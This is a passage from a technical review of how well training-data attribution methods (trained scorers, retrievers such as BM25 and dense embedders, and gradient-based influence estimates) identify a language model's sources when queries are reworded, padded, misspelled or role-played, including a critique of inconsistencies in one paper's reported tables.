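A recall of 17.7% could mean that ScoringModel works poorly on indirect questions or that the models' responses rarely contained the fact. Suppose ScoringModel finds the source 80% of the time when the response contains the fact and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The models would then have given the fact in about 17% of their responses, and the scorer would work well on indirect questions. But if the models gave the fact every time, the scorer's success rate would be 17.7%. Reporting recall separately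 for responses with and without the reference answer would distinguish these cases.

The high recall on clean questions does not show that the models had learned the articles. ScoringModel's scores on these questions lie between 76.5 and 78.2 for all nine models, which range from 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Models so different in size would be unlikely to answer equally well, so the scorer probably relied on the question, which was the same for every model and usually includes the topic. A retriever can find the lighthouse article from the question alone, even if the model's answer has the wrong glassmaker.

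In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Gemma models on realistic documents about fictional events, then tested them with four-option questions. Accuracy rose even though the training text contained no questions, and it rose more in larger models. But it rose almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. The models had apparently learned what kind of answer such documents tend to contain, along with some of the facts.

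Li and colleagues mention no ordinary text in their training mixture. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made fiction 5% of each batch and filled the rest with ordinary web text, because at 50% or 100% the models appeared to memorize the wording without ever generalizing. The paraphrases Li and colleagues used may have helped, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on varied documents transferred better to questions than training on structured lists of facts. Still, a model could have learned to continue the lighthouse article without being able to answer a question about it, particularly a riddle.

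Some of the indirect rewrites may also have been multi-hop, although the template does not specify this. Multi-hop questions are hard for language models even when they can recall each fact separately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly but stayed at chance on held-out questions that required using two facts in sequence.

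### Hidden states and text embeddings as inputs

Li and colleagues compared three inputs to ScoringModel (hidden states, text embeddings and the two joined), averaging over the nine models. Text embeddings did best on clean questions, with recall in the high 70s. They also did best on indirect questions, where every input did badly. Under obfuscation the order reversed, with hidden states scoring about twice as high as the joined input and more than three times as high as text embeddings. The joined input did best on role-play and scored about the same as hidden states on noise.

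Li and colleagues conclude that hidden states carry information about the source that depends less on surface wording. That may be right, but the comparison changes both the type of representation and the text it covers. The text embeddings cover the question and the answer, so under obfuscation they include the misleading substitutes, while the hidden states apparently represent the response. Part of the hidden states' advantage could therefore come from leaving out the question. Results from the untrained retrievers, which use no hidden states, suggest that this part is large, since MiniLM averaged 38.6 under obfuscation with the answer alone and 12.9 with the question included.

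The experiment lacks a control version of ScoringModel trained on text embeddings of the response alone. If this version did as well on obfuscated queries as the one that uses hidden states, an auditor could get the same benefit without access to the language model. The response-only version would presumably do poorly on clean questions with short answers, where the question supplies most of the clues.

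### Larger models or weaker baselines

ScoringModel's lead over the best baseline is largest on some of the larger language models. Li and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of larger models encode more recoverable information about sources. The table gives the averages over the four transformed conditions, in order of model size.

| Language model | Best baseline | ScoringModel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
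| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.9 | 40.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 49.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32.1 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9 | 46.6 | 8.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 42.0 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 41.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 51.1 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.3 | 50.4 | 20.0 |

ScoringModel's lead over the baselines is wider on larger models, mostly because the baselines score lower on them. ScoringModel scored 51.1 on Llama-3.1-8B and 49.2 on Llama-3.2-1B, which is roughly one-eighth the size, while the best baselines scored 24.2 and 44.4. Averaged over the four models with up to 3 billion parameters, ScoringModel scored 45.5 and the baselines 38.6. Over the five larger models, the averages were 46.3 and 28.0. ScoringModel's own scores barely rise with model size, which suggests that larger models don't encode much more about their sources.

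Longer or vaguer responses could be one reason the baselines are so weak on four of the larger models, but there are signs that Li and colleagues calculated these baselines differently. On the five models with stronger baselines, SteerFuse beats its own text component, question-and-answer MiniLM, by at most 1.2 points on clean questions. On the other four, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it scores about twice as high as MiniLM. Yet Li and colleagues report an average gain from fusion of only 2.0 points over the better of its two components, and they do not consider the activation score a strong ranker by itself.

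The results at stricter cut-offs make the discrepancy easier to see. These are the scores on clean questions:

| Scorer and language model | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (QA), TinyLlama | 57.0 | 72.2 | 77.1 |
| MiniLM (QA), Mistral-7B | 11.5 | 36.4 | 40.6 |
| SteerFuse, Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 72.6 | 77.4 |

SteerFuse on Mistral-7B has almost the same pattern of scores as plain MiniLM on TinyLlama. The simplest explanation is that MiniLM would also have reached about 77 on Mistral-7B if Li and colleagues had evaluated it the same way, though only their code could confirm this. ScoringModel's apparent lead on Mistral-7B would then nearly disappear on clean and role-played questions, where it is only 0.3 points ahead of SteerFuse. Training helped little on TinyLlama, where the baseline looks sound. ScoringModel beats MiniLM there by 1.1 points on clean questions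 and 3.6 under role-play, but trails it by 1.2 on indirect ones.

BGE's question-and-answer scores have the suspicious profile on all nine models, with 8.5% to 12.8% at rank 1 on clean questions and about three times as much in the first five. BGE may have been added late. In the abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues count seven baselines and report a best-baseline average of 35.0, but the full paper has eleven baselines and an average of 37.3. Removing both versions of BGE and both of Contriever leaves seven baselines, and the best-baseline average from the paper's tables is then 35.7.

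### Jumps between Recall@5 and Recall@10

ScoringModel's results contain a stranger inconsistency. Going from five results to ten normally adds a few points, but on Qwen2.5-7B under obfuscation it raises ScoringModel from 14.4 to 50.8. Question-and-answer MiniLM, which also starts at 14.4, rises to 18.3.

| Language model and query | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, obfuscated | 7.8 | 14.4 | 50.8 |
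| Llama-2-7B, obfuscated | 4.9 | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| TinyLlama, obfuscated | 2.4 | 4.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, clean | 40.5 | 53.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, indirect | 1.8 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, obfuscated | 40.5 | 53.9 | 59.5 |

Only the last row has the usual pattern. Taken literally, the first row means that the highest-ranked correct source was at ranks 2 to 5 for 6.6% of the queries and at ranks 6 to 10 for 36.4%. A scorer that gets so many sources into the first ten should place far more of them in the first five. Differences between training runs can't explain this, since the standard deviation for this case was 1.2 points.

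The choice of input features may be the cause. Since Li and colleagues selected the input using clean questions, they should often have ended up with text embeddings, which do very badly under obfuscation. On Qwen2.5-7B, Recall@5 falls from 70.9 for clean questions to 14.4 for obfuscated ones, as one would expect from text embeddings. On Llama-3.2-3B, it falls only from 53.6 to 50.0, which looks more like the result of using hidden states.

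The Recall@10 figures combine the strengths of both, with 77.2 and 50.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and 76.5 and 56.8 on Llama-3.2-3B. That pattern would arise if Li and colleagues had used different features for the two sets of tables, and in particular if the Recall@10 tables contained the best input for each *condition*. The transformed scores would then be too high for an auditor who has to choose an input in advance. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the two sets of tables agree on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues do not report which input they selected for any model. They link to an anonymized repository for their data and code, which might show which inputs they used, but Microsoft's page for the paper lists neither data nor code.

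The query types rank in the same order of harm either way. ScoringModel's average Recall@5 is 66.9 on clean questions, 56.3 under role-play, 53.5 with noise, 31.7 under obfuscation and 10.7 on indirect questions. However, it does not always beat simpler methods. Under obfuscation, answer-only MiniLM averages 35.0, so an auditor who read five documents per response would have done slightly better with the untrained retriever.

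## Experiments on gradient-based attribution

Li and colleagues did not run a gradient-based scorer on their planted documents, and a limited search found no other experiment that tests one on role-played, padded or indirect questions. The closest experiments measure how a gradient-based ranking changes when someone paraphrases the query, when the model writes a new response, or when the gradient comes from several questions at once.

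### From a gradient to a score

Most of these scorers are based on two formulas that estimate how training on a document z affected the loss on a query z′. Here, a query is a prompt together with the model's response.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run step by step. If step t uses document z and has size η_t, it moves the parameters by −η_t∇L(θ_t, z). To a first approximation, the loss on the query then falls by η_t times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these falls over all the steps that used the document:

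$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t,z')^{\top}\, \nabla L(\theta_t,z)$$

The score is the total reduction in the query's loss from training steps on z. Large models are rarely saved after every step, so practical versions use a few checkpoints or only the final model.

Influence functions estimate the parameters that training would have reached without a given document z. Suppose training has reached the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over n documents. Giving z a little extra weight ε moves this minimum by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient gives the approximate change in the query's loss. Dropping the factor 1/n, which is the same for every document, leaves the influence score given earlier, ∇L(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

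Weighting by the inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking that plain dot products give. For example, if a query in a two-parameter model has gradient (1, 1), document A has gradient (4, 1) and document B has gradient (0, 3), the dot products are 5 for A and 3 for B, so A ranks first. If the loss has second derivatives of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter tightly, and removing one document barely moves it. The influence scores are then 4/10 + 1 = 1.4 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first.

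TracIn takes less compute than influence functions, but it also estimates a different effect. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated both effects accurately for a small image classifier. The ranking by the effect of one extra training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of reoptimizing the model. Replacing the loss with another measure of the model's behavior, such as the raw score for a class, also changed the ranking considerably. Two gradient methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

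The derivation of influence functions also requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually don't meet this condition, and that the standard fixes shift the result away from the effect of removing a document.

In both formulas, rewording the query changes only the query's gradient and leaves the documents' gradients the same.

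### A paraphrased response and a new one

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, measured how well the query's gradient survives two kinds of change. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter version of the open language model OLMo and 988 prompt-response pairs from its fine-tuning data. For the first set of queries, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the prompt and response in every pair. For the second, they kept the paraphrased prompts but had OLMo write its own responses.

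The task was to find the original pair among five candidates. Hinterleitner and colleagues used BM25 to select training examples worded similarly to the query, and made sure the original was always included. They then picked the candidate whose gradient had the highest cosine similarity to the query's, using the final model and no Hessian. The table shows how often that candidate was the original. The rows for single matrix types are averages over the model's 16 layers.

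| Gradient taken from | Prompt and response paraphrased | Prompt paraphrased, new response |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| MLP gate matrices | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| Attention query matrices | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention value matrices | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Best selected subset | 99.8% | about 36% |
| Random guess | 20% | 20% |

With 988 queries, 21.8% is within sampling error of guessing. Both conditions used the same paraphrased prompts, so the new responses caused the drop. The responses also make up most of the text, with a median length of 369 tokens compared with 21 for the prompts.

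Some of the few failures in the paraphrased condition arose because GPT-4o-mini carried out the instruction instead of rewording it, which happened for less than 1% of the prompts. For example, it replaced a request to translate a German sentence about a train with an English sentence about a train, so the task was no longer the same.

Hinterleitner and colleagues built the subset by starting with the most accurate of the model's 113 weight matrices and repeatedly adding the one that gave the highest accuracy. With new responses, a small subset reached about 36%, and adding more matrices eventually lowered accuracy. They describe no separate queries for testing the selection, so part of the gain may come from fitting these 988 queries. Even if none of it does, the subset fails to pick the original from only five candidates almost two times in three.

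Hinterleitner and colleagues argue that a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original, so a method that can't match the two is unreliable. This requirement is reasonable for a paraphrased response, but not necessarily for a new one. When the model answers a question about whether brain cells can move, it may draw on any of the 1.3 trillion tokens of its pretraining, or on the other fine-tuning datasets. The one fine-tuning example with the same question may have contributed almost nothing. If none of the five candidates had much effect on the response, no ranking of them is right or wrong, and 20% is the expected result.

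So the low figure doesn't prove the attributions wrong. Proving that would require retraining the model without the original example and finding that the response became much less probable. The 99.3% is equally weak evidence that attributions are correct, because it shows only that gradients can be used to identify a near-copy, which a text retriever could probably do too.

Whatever its cause, the result is discouraging for an auditor who wants to find the example with the matching question. Role-play or an indirect question usually leads to a new response, and new responses reduced the gradient cosine to roughly chance accuracy.

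One possible reason is that gradients respond strongly to the form of an answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote each of five benchmarks, including trivia, grade-school mathematics and code, in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: a yes-or-no judgment, a choice among four options, and a structured record. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format class had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise in the individual gradients, while those from the same benchmark in different classes averaged about zero. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining onwards.

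If the original example is an essay and the model now answers with a numbered list, a similar effect could separate their gradients. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and the formats they compared differ much more than two essays do. They also averaged over all pairs of examples from two datasets of 64, so at most one pair in 64 compares the same question in two formats. Their result shows that the gradient barely reflects a shared task when the format changes, though it might reflect a shared question more.

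### Influence functions against BM25

Akyürek and colleagues (2022) ran the early experiment in which BM25 beat a gradient method and an embedding search. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the gradient method was TracIn, and the task was to find the template sentences from which a fine-tuned model had learned new facts. Grosse and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian. They inspected the results by hand and found that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did, although larger models also showed more abstract connections.

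None of this work removed the relevant text and retrained the model to check that the text had mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for facts and four grammatical patterns. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain the fact or pattern. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, to ensure that the removed sentences had made a difference.

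Each test item pairs a correct sentence s⁺ with an incorrect one s⁻, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked the training sentences by the difference in influence:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-)$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two sentences have in common. The table shows the share of relevant sentences among the first ten results, for the best of three approximations of influence functions.

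| Pattern or fact | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | up to 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" (word order in questions) | up to 51% | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (words that need a negation) | up to 51% | lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | up to 35% | lower |
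| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, and TrackStar on facts. The plain gradient cosine, which Hinterleitner and colleagues used, was consistently the weakest of the three. A better approximation of the Hessian might therefore have improved their 21.8% result, but nobody has tried it on their task.

The influence methods' apparent advantage over BM25 on facts depends on the form of the query. When BM25 scores "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels and only the countries remain, so any sentence about France scores well. Ranking by the correct sentence alone improved BM25 substantially. The subtraction probably also explains BM25's perfect score on reflexives, since it leaves little except the pronoun to search for. Ranking by the correct sentence alone is more realistic, because an auditor normally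 has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. However, the influence methods did not work well on reflexives and negation without the subtraction.

The evidence on facts is also limited. Removing the relevant sentences lowered the models' accuracy by less than four points, and only 52 facts from Common Corpus and 261 from Wikipedia passed the before-and-after test. The benchmark includes three wordings of every fact, so the same set-up could show directly whether rewording a query changes an influence ranking.

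Precision of this kind counts a sentence as relevant only if it contains the pattern or fact, and influential text often doesn't. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they discarded the sentences that contain it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained a small model from scratch. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than it did after removing BM25's 60,000 top-ranked sentences.

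The sentences that Dai and colleagues removed would all count as errors in a precision test, even though the model had learned from them. A gradient-based method that is worse than BM25 at finding matching text is therefore worse at support attribution, but not necessarily at influence attribution.

### Pooling the gradients of several questions

The gradient from one question reflects that question's wording and response as well as the behavior of interest. Averaging gradients over many questions should reduce the influence of individual wordings and responses. If each gradient is the sum of a shared component and an independent, question-specific component, averaging Q gradients keeps the shared component and shrinks the question-specific one by a factor of √Q. About 21% of the question-specific component remains with 22 questions and about 15% with 44, so doubling the number of questions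 should change the ranking little.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, obtained a result that fits this reasoning. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education. Such training also makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and they wanted to know which examples contribute most to this. They sampled ten answers from the fine-tuned model to each of 44 test questions and had another model score them. They then averaged the answers' gradients, giving good and bad answers opposite signs, which removed much of what the answers had in common.

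To check the rankings, Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. In the main experiment, the model trained on the most influential tenth gave harmful answers at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth at a rate about 20 points lower. The relation between group and harmful answers was very similar whether they used gradients from 22, 36 or all 44 questions.

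This shows that the rankings stayed about equally useful, but not that they listed the same examples in the same order, because examples could move between groups without changing the groups' average effect. The smaller sets of questions also came from the full set, so their gradients overlap with the full average. The comparison varied the number of questions but not their wording.

There is better evidence that pooled gradients carry over to new questions. Paulo and colleagues built rankings from one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, and these predicted harmful answers to the other types almost as well as to the same type. Dai and colleagues pooled between 307 and 462 sentence pairs per pattern and used separate pairs to measure the effect of removing sentences.

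Someone auditing a single disputed response has nothing to average, as with Hinterleitner and colleagues' queries. Some instability is normal even when the question stays the same. Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random seeds and found rank correlations of only 0.75 to 0.85 between the resulting influence scores. A rewording that changed the ranking by that much would be no more disruptive than a second training run.

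### How far the families agree

The planted-document experiment's results on role-play and noise may not hold for gradient-based scorers, which seem to agree little with text retrievers. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and compared twelve scorers on 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Only scorers of the same family reliably predicted each other's choices between two documents. Across full rankings, the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scorers was negligible.

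Even gradient-based scorers agree with each other less than their prediction accuracy suggests. Plain gradient similarity and its Hessian-corrected version predicted each other's pairwise choices well, although the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the two scorers agree on the relative importance of individual documents. However, they fitted a separate prediction rule for every query, and the rule could give the other scorer's scores a negative weight. A scorer that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order would then count as a perfect predictor. If the two rankings agreed for some queries and were reversed for others, accuracy would be high and the average correlation would be close to zero. An auditor could not tell whether the rankings agreed or were reversed for a given response.

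Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 comparisons of the documents that different scorers ranked as most similar. On mathematics and programming tasks, gradient-based and embedding-based scorers often grouped examples with a similar structure, such as a solution broken into steps, which fits the sensitivity to format that Kim and colleagues measured. Stock phrases that recur across examples, including templates that assign the model a persona, often skewed BM25's rankings. This is a small reason to expect that a role-play frame would disturb BM25 more than a gradient-based scorer. But the persona text in these datasets appears in both the training documents and the queries, whereas a role-play frame around an auditor's question would normally have no counterpart in the source.

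## Search experiments with reworded, padded and misspelled queries

A changed prompt can mislead a scorer in two ways, and search experiments isolate one of them because a search engine takes only the query as input. Changing the query's wording does not change which documents are correct, because the question still has the same answer. These experiments also cover misspelling and paraphrase, which the planted-document experiment did not test.

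### Many wordings for one need

UQV100 is a collection of queries that crowd workers wrote after reading short "backstories". In one backstory, someone has heard about a cheap computer called the Raspberry Pi, is thinking about buying one and wonders what it costs. The collection covers 100 backstories, with an average of 57.7 different queries for each, even after spelling correction.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) sorted pairs of queries written for the same backstory by the kind of change between them. The table gives each kind's share of the 653 labels they assigned to 550 pairs, some of which showed more than one kind.

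| Change | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 33% |
| Broader or narrower question | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 26% |
| Full question or keywords | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 18% |
| Different aspect | "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" / "signs of spider bite" | 17% |
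| Word order | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 6% |
| Misspelling | "raspberry pi" / "raspeberry pi" | not counted |

Penha and colleagues added the misspelling category themselves because the collection's spelling had already been corrected. The boundaries between categories are not sharp, and the three annotators agreed only moderately.

People with the same need often ask different questions. Broader, narrower and shifted questions make up 43% of the changes, and the right document for these may be different. The experiments below mostly leave out such changes and try to keep the intended answer fixed, so they cover little more than half of the variation in what people wrote.

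### Ten generators and seven rankers

Penha and colleagues used ten automatic generators to test the changes that preserve a query's meaning. Three misspell one word, two turn a question into keywords, one swaps two words and four paraphrase. They ran the generators on 43 web queries from the TREC-DL-2019 benchmark and 200 open-ended questions from another benchmark, ANTIQUE, and discarded the variations that failed a manual check.

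Their measure was nDCG@10, which scores the quality of the first ten results and weights relevant documents more when they rank higher. All nDCG@10 scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100. On average across seven rankers, a valid variation lowered the score by about 21% relative to the clean score on the web queries and 19% on the open-ended questions.

Spelling errors lowered scores the most. Swapping two neighboring letters in one word of each web query cut BM25's score from 48.0 to 27.5, and replacing a letter with a random character cut it to 23.1. Swapping two whole words had almost no effect. BM25's score stayed the same because it ignores word order, and the score of a ranker built on the language model BERT fell from 64.5 to 63.5.

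Much of the neural rankers' apparent fragility in this experiment came from BM25. Two of the seven rankers match words, and the other five only reordered the top 100 documents that BM25 had found. If a typing error made BM25 miss the right document, BERT could not rank it. When Penha and colleagues gave BM25 the original query and used the variation only in the second stage, the average loss fell from about 20% to 9%.

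### Dense retrievers built on language models

A dense retriever searches the whole corpus, so it doesn't depend on BM25 in this way. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers with changes adapted from the 2021 experiment. Two of them, Contriever and BGE-M3, are relatively small models from the older, BERT-style generation. The other six build on large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three of these (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) are general-purpose retrievers that take an instruction along with the query, and three (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) specialize in questions that require reasoning.

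The queries came from four datasets: MS MARCO (short web searches), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages) and FiQA (finance). The misspelling condition altered one keyword of more than three letters. The synonym condition replaced one word, for example changing "come out" to "arriving out" in a question about an iPhone's release. The other conditions swapped two words, removed function words such as "the", or paraphrased the whole question by machine, sometimes by translating it into another language and back. Because the programs that altered the queries choose words at random, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues repeated everything with five random seeds.

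The table shows the drop rates, meaning the share of the clean nDCG@10 that each change cost.

| Change | MS MARCO | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One word misspelled | Qwen3, Linq and GTE 6–12%; BGE-M3 about 17%; DIVER and ReasonEmbed about 27%; Contriever about 42% | Contriever about 24% on Natural Questions |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 22–27% | large for most retrievers |
| Whole question paraphrased | 13–20% | about 3% on HotpotQA |
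| Function words removed | 3–10% | BGE-M3 about 20% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA |

One typing error per query lowers Contriever's score on MS MARCO by 42%, from 40.7 to about 24. BM25 scores 21.8 there with correct spelling, so the error removes most of Contriever's lead over it. The three general-purpose retrievers start slightly higher than Contriever, between 43.7 and 46.0, and keep nearly all of their scores when queries are misspelled.

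Misspelling was the worst change in 2021, but for these three a single synonym now does at least twice as much harm, and the newer retrievers have little advantage over the older ones against synonyms. Oddly, replacing one word does more harm than paraphrasing the whole question, perhaps partly because of how the queries were generated. The synonym generator can produce queries a person would not type, such as "When did the apple iphone se arriving out", while a paraphrasing model tends to keep the important nouns and, as Penha and colleagues noticed, sometimes returns the question unchanged. The results may therefore overstate the harm from synonyms and understate the harm from paraphrases.

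Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing reduces retrieval performance so little on HotpotQA because its questions are longer, averaging 17.6 words compared with 6 for MS MARCO queries.

Swapping two words affected some of the newer retrievers more than Contriever, which lost only about 3% on Natural Questions. GTE was the most stable overall, but the reason is unknown because its developers have not published the details of its training. Within the Qwen3 family, larger retrievers were more stable. Misspelling lowered the Natural Questions score of the smallest one (0.6 billion parameters) by 17.4% and that of the 8-billion-parameter version by 10.1%.

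Specialized training for reasoning did not make retrievers more stable. On MS MARCO, DIVER and ReasonEmbed lost more than twice as much performance to spelling errors as the general-purpose retrievers, though both groups are built on large language models.

### Padding, heavier typing errors and BM25

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested both BM25 and padded queries, which Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues left out of their test. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds documents and a language model answers from them. Perçin and colleagues measured the two stages separately, so their retrieval figures don't depend on the language model's answers.

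GPT-4o rewrote each question five times in each of three ways. It added redundant information, which turned a plain question about when the Cannes film festival takes place into a sentence of more than 40 words about actors, industry professionals and a picturesque city in France. It also made questions more formal or more ambiguous, for instance by asking when the festival "might" be held. A program added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. The table shows Recall@5 on Natural Questions, with BM25 searching only the text of each passage.

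| Query | BGE-base | Contriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.6 | 58.6 | 35.9 |
| More formal | 61.7 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| Redundant text added | 55.1 | 52.1 | 23.6 |
| More ambiguous | 51.6 | 47.3 | 23.6 |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 50.0 | 45.4 | 25.9 |
| Typing errors in 25% of words | 34.4 | 31.0 | 17.1 |

Padding lowers BM25's scores far more than those of the dense retrievers. On Natural Questions, BM25 loses 34% of its clean score and BGE loses 15%. The losses are 26% and 7% on HotpotQA, and 45% and 8% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. On BioASQ, BM25 scores higher than BGE with clean queries (45.2 against 36.1) but lower with padded ones (25.0 against 33.0). BM25's larger losses make sense because it matches words, so a long aside about filmmakers raises the score of every passage about filmmakers. A version of BM25 that also searches titles loses less than standard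 BM25 on all three datasets.

Perçin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that word matching withstands typing errors better than dense retrieval does. With errors in a quarter of the words, BM25 loses 19 points on Natural Questions and BGE loses 30, but BM25's clean score was much lower, so its loss is slightly larger as a share of that score (52% against 47%). On HotpotQA, BM25 loses a slightly smaller share than BGE (31% against 34%). On BioASQ, BM25 loses more both in points (15 against 8) and as a share. This level of error is the most damaging change in the table for all three retrievers.

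GPT-4o padded these queries with material about the subject of the question, and some of it may have helped, since "France" is a clue to the Cannes festival. The umbrella filler in the planted-document experiment had nothing to do with lighthouses. Irrelevant filler seems to hurt dense retrievers much more than relevant padding does. With it, question-and-answer MiniLM lost about a third of its clean recall, and BGE and MPNet lost more than half. The comparison is rough because the corpora and cut-offs differ, but the 15% loss on Natural Questions probably underestimates the effect of irrelevant noise.

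Perçin and colleagues also measured whether the language model's output contained the correct answer. On Natural Questions, these results rose and fell with retrieval, but on BioASQ they did not. Padding the BioASQ queries barely affected BGE's retrieval but made the answers much worse. The answers also got worse when the language model received only correct documents, so the failure happened after retrieval. A reader who saw only the final-answer results would wrongly blame the retriever.

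### Tone, grammar and rewrites by people

Users also differ in politeness, formality and command of grammar. Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Style*, took 5,000 questions from each of four datasets and had GPT-4o-mini make them less formal, more polite or harder to read. They created grammatical errors by adding typos and by translating questions into Afrikaans and back. They measured Recall@5 for Contriever and a newer dense retriever, ModernBERT Embed.

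Averaged over the datasets and both retrievers, round-trip translation lowered scores by 19.6% relative to clean queries, typing errors by 18.5% and politeness by only 6.5%. Translation sometimes damages names as well as grammar. In one published example, the ship HMS Blankney comes back as "HMS Blankey", misspelling the word most useful for retrieval.

Informality had the most uneven effect. On MS MARCO, it lowered Contriever's performance by 40.4%, the largest drop in the study, and ModernBERT's by 15.6%. A typical informal query is "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" The chatty wording leaves the question intact, so informality and politeness are the closest conditions to role-play in these search experiments, though neither gives the speaker an occupation or a document to write. The direction of the change also matters. In Perçin and colleagues'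 experiment on Natural Questions, making questions more formal lowered BGE's performance by less than 5%.

Cao and colleagues argue that the loss does not depend on how much longer the query becomes. Their evidence is that informal versions added about 14 tokens on average, while translated versions were slightly shorter but did more consistent harm. Because these are two quite different changes, the comparison does not show whether long chatty framing does more damage than short chatty framing.

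Many of the missing documents were still in the results but ranked lower. Contriever's loss from typing errors was 22.2% when counting the first five documents and 12.0% when counting the first hundred. An auditor who read further down the list would recover some of the sources.

In the study's final answers on Natural Questions, polite wording reduced the share that contained the right answer by 4.7%, but the share that exactly matched the reference answer by 44.6%. Cao and colleagues point out that polite questions sometimes lead the language model to give wordier answers. For example, "It was written by Stephen King" fails an exact match with "Stephen King", even though nothing has gone wrong in retrieval.

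All the rewrites so far came from programs or language models. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to reword 600 questions, twice each. They studied adaptive retrieval, in which the language model decides whether to search and what to search for. The human rewordings were shorter than both the originals and the machine-made variations, and often left out cues. They hurt performance about as much as spelling errors did. With Contriever as the search engine, a 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions in one multi-hop dataset, 45.8% of the misspelled ones and 43.4% of the human rewordings.

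These figures measure final answers, which depend on whether the language model searches and what it searches for. The model's decision whether to search changed between the original question and at least one human rewrite in up to 55% of cases. Its queries can also change. For a question about the directors of two films, both versions began with nearly identical searches, but with the human rewrite the model later searched for a "korean movie director" and missed the relevant page. Jang and colleagues confirmed more generally that later searches retrieved a relevant document less often for human rewrites than for the original questions.

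The size of the drop is also uncertain because the main comparison may involve partly different questions. Only 100 questions per dataset have human versions, while the machine-made variations cover 500. A separate comparison in the same study, for the same model and dataset, shows a drop of only 3.9 points, from 61.0% to 57.1%. The annotators are also imperfect stand-ins for ordinary users, since they were researchers in or near language technology and had seen the correct answer before writing.

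### Queries that describe without naming

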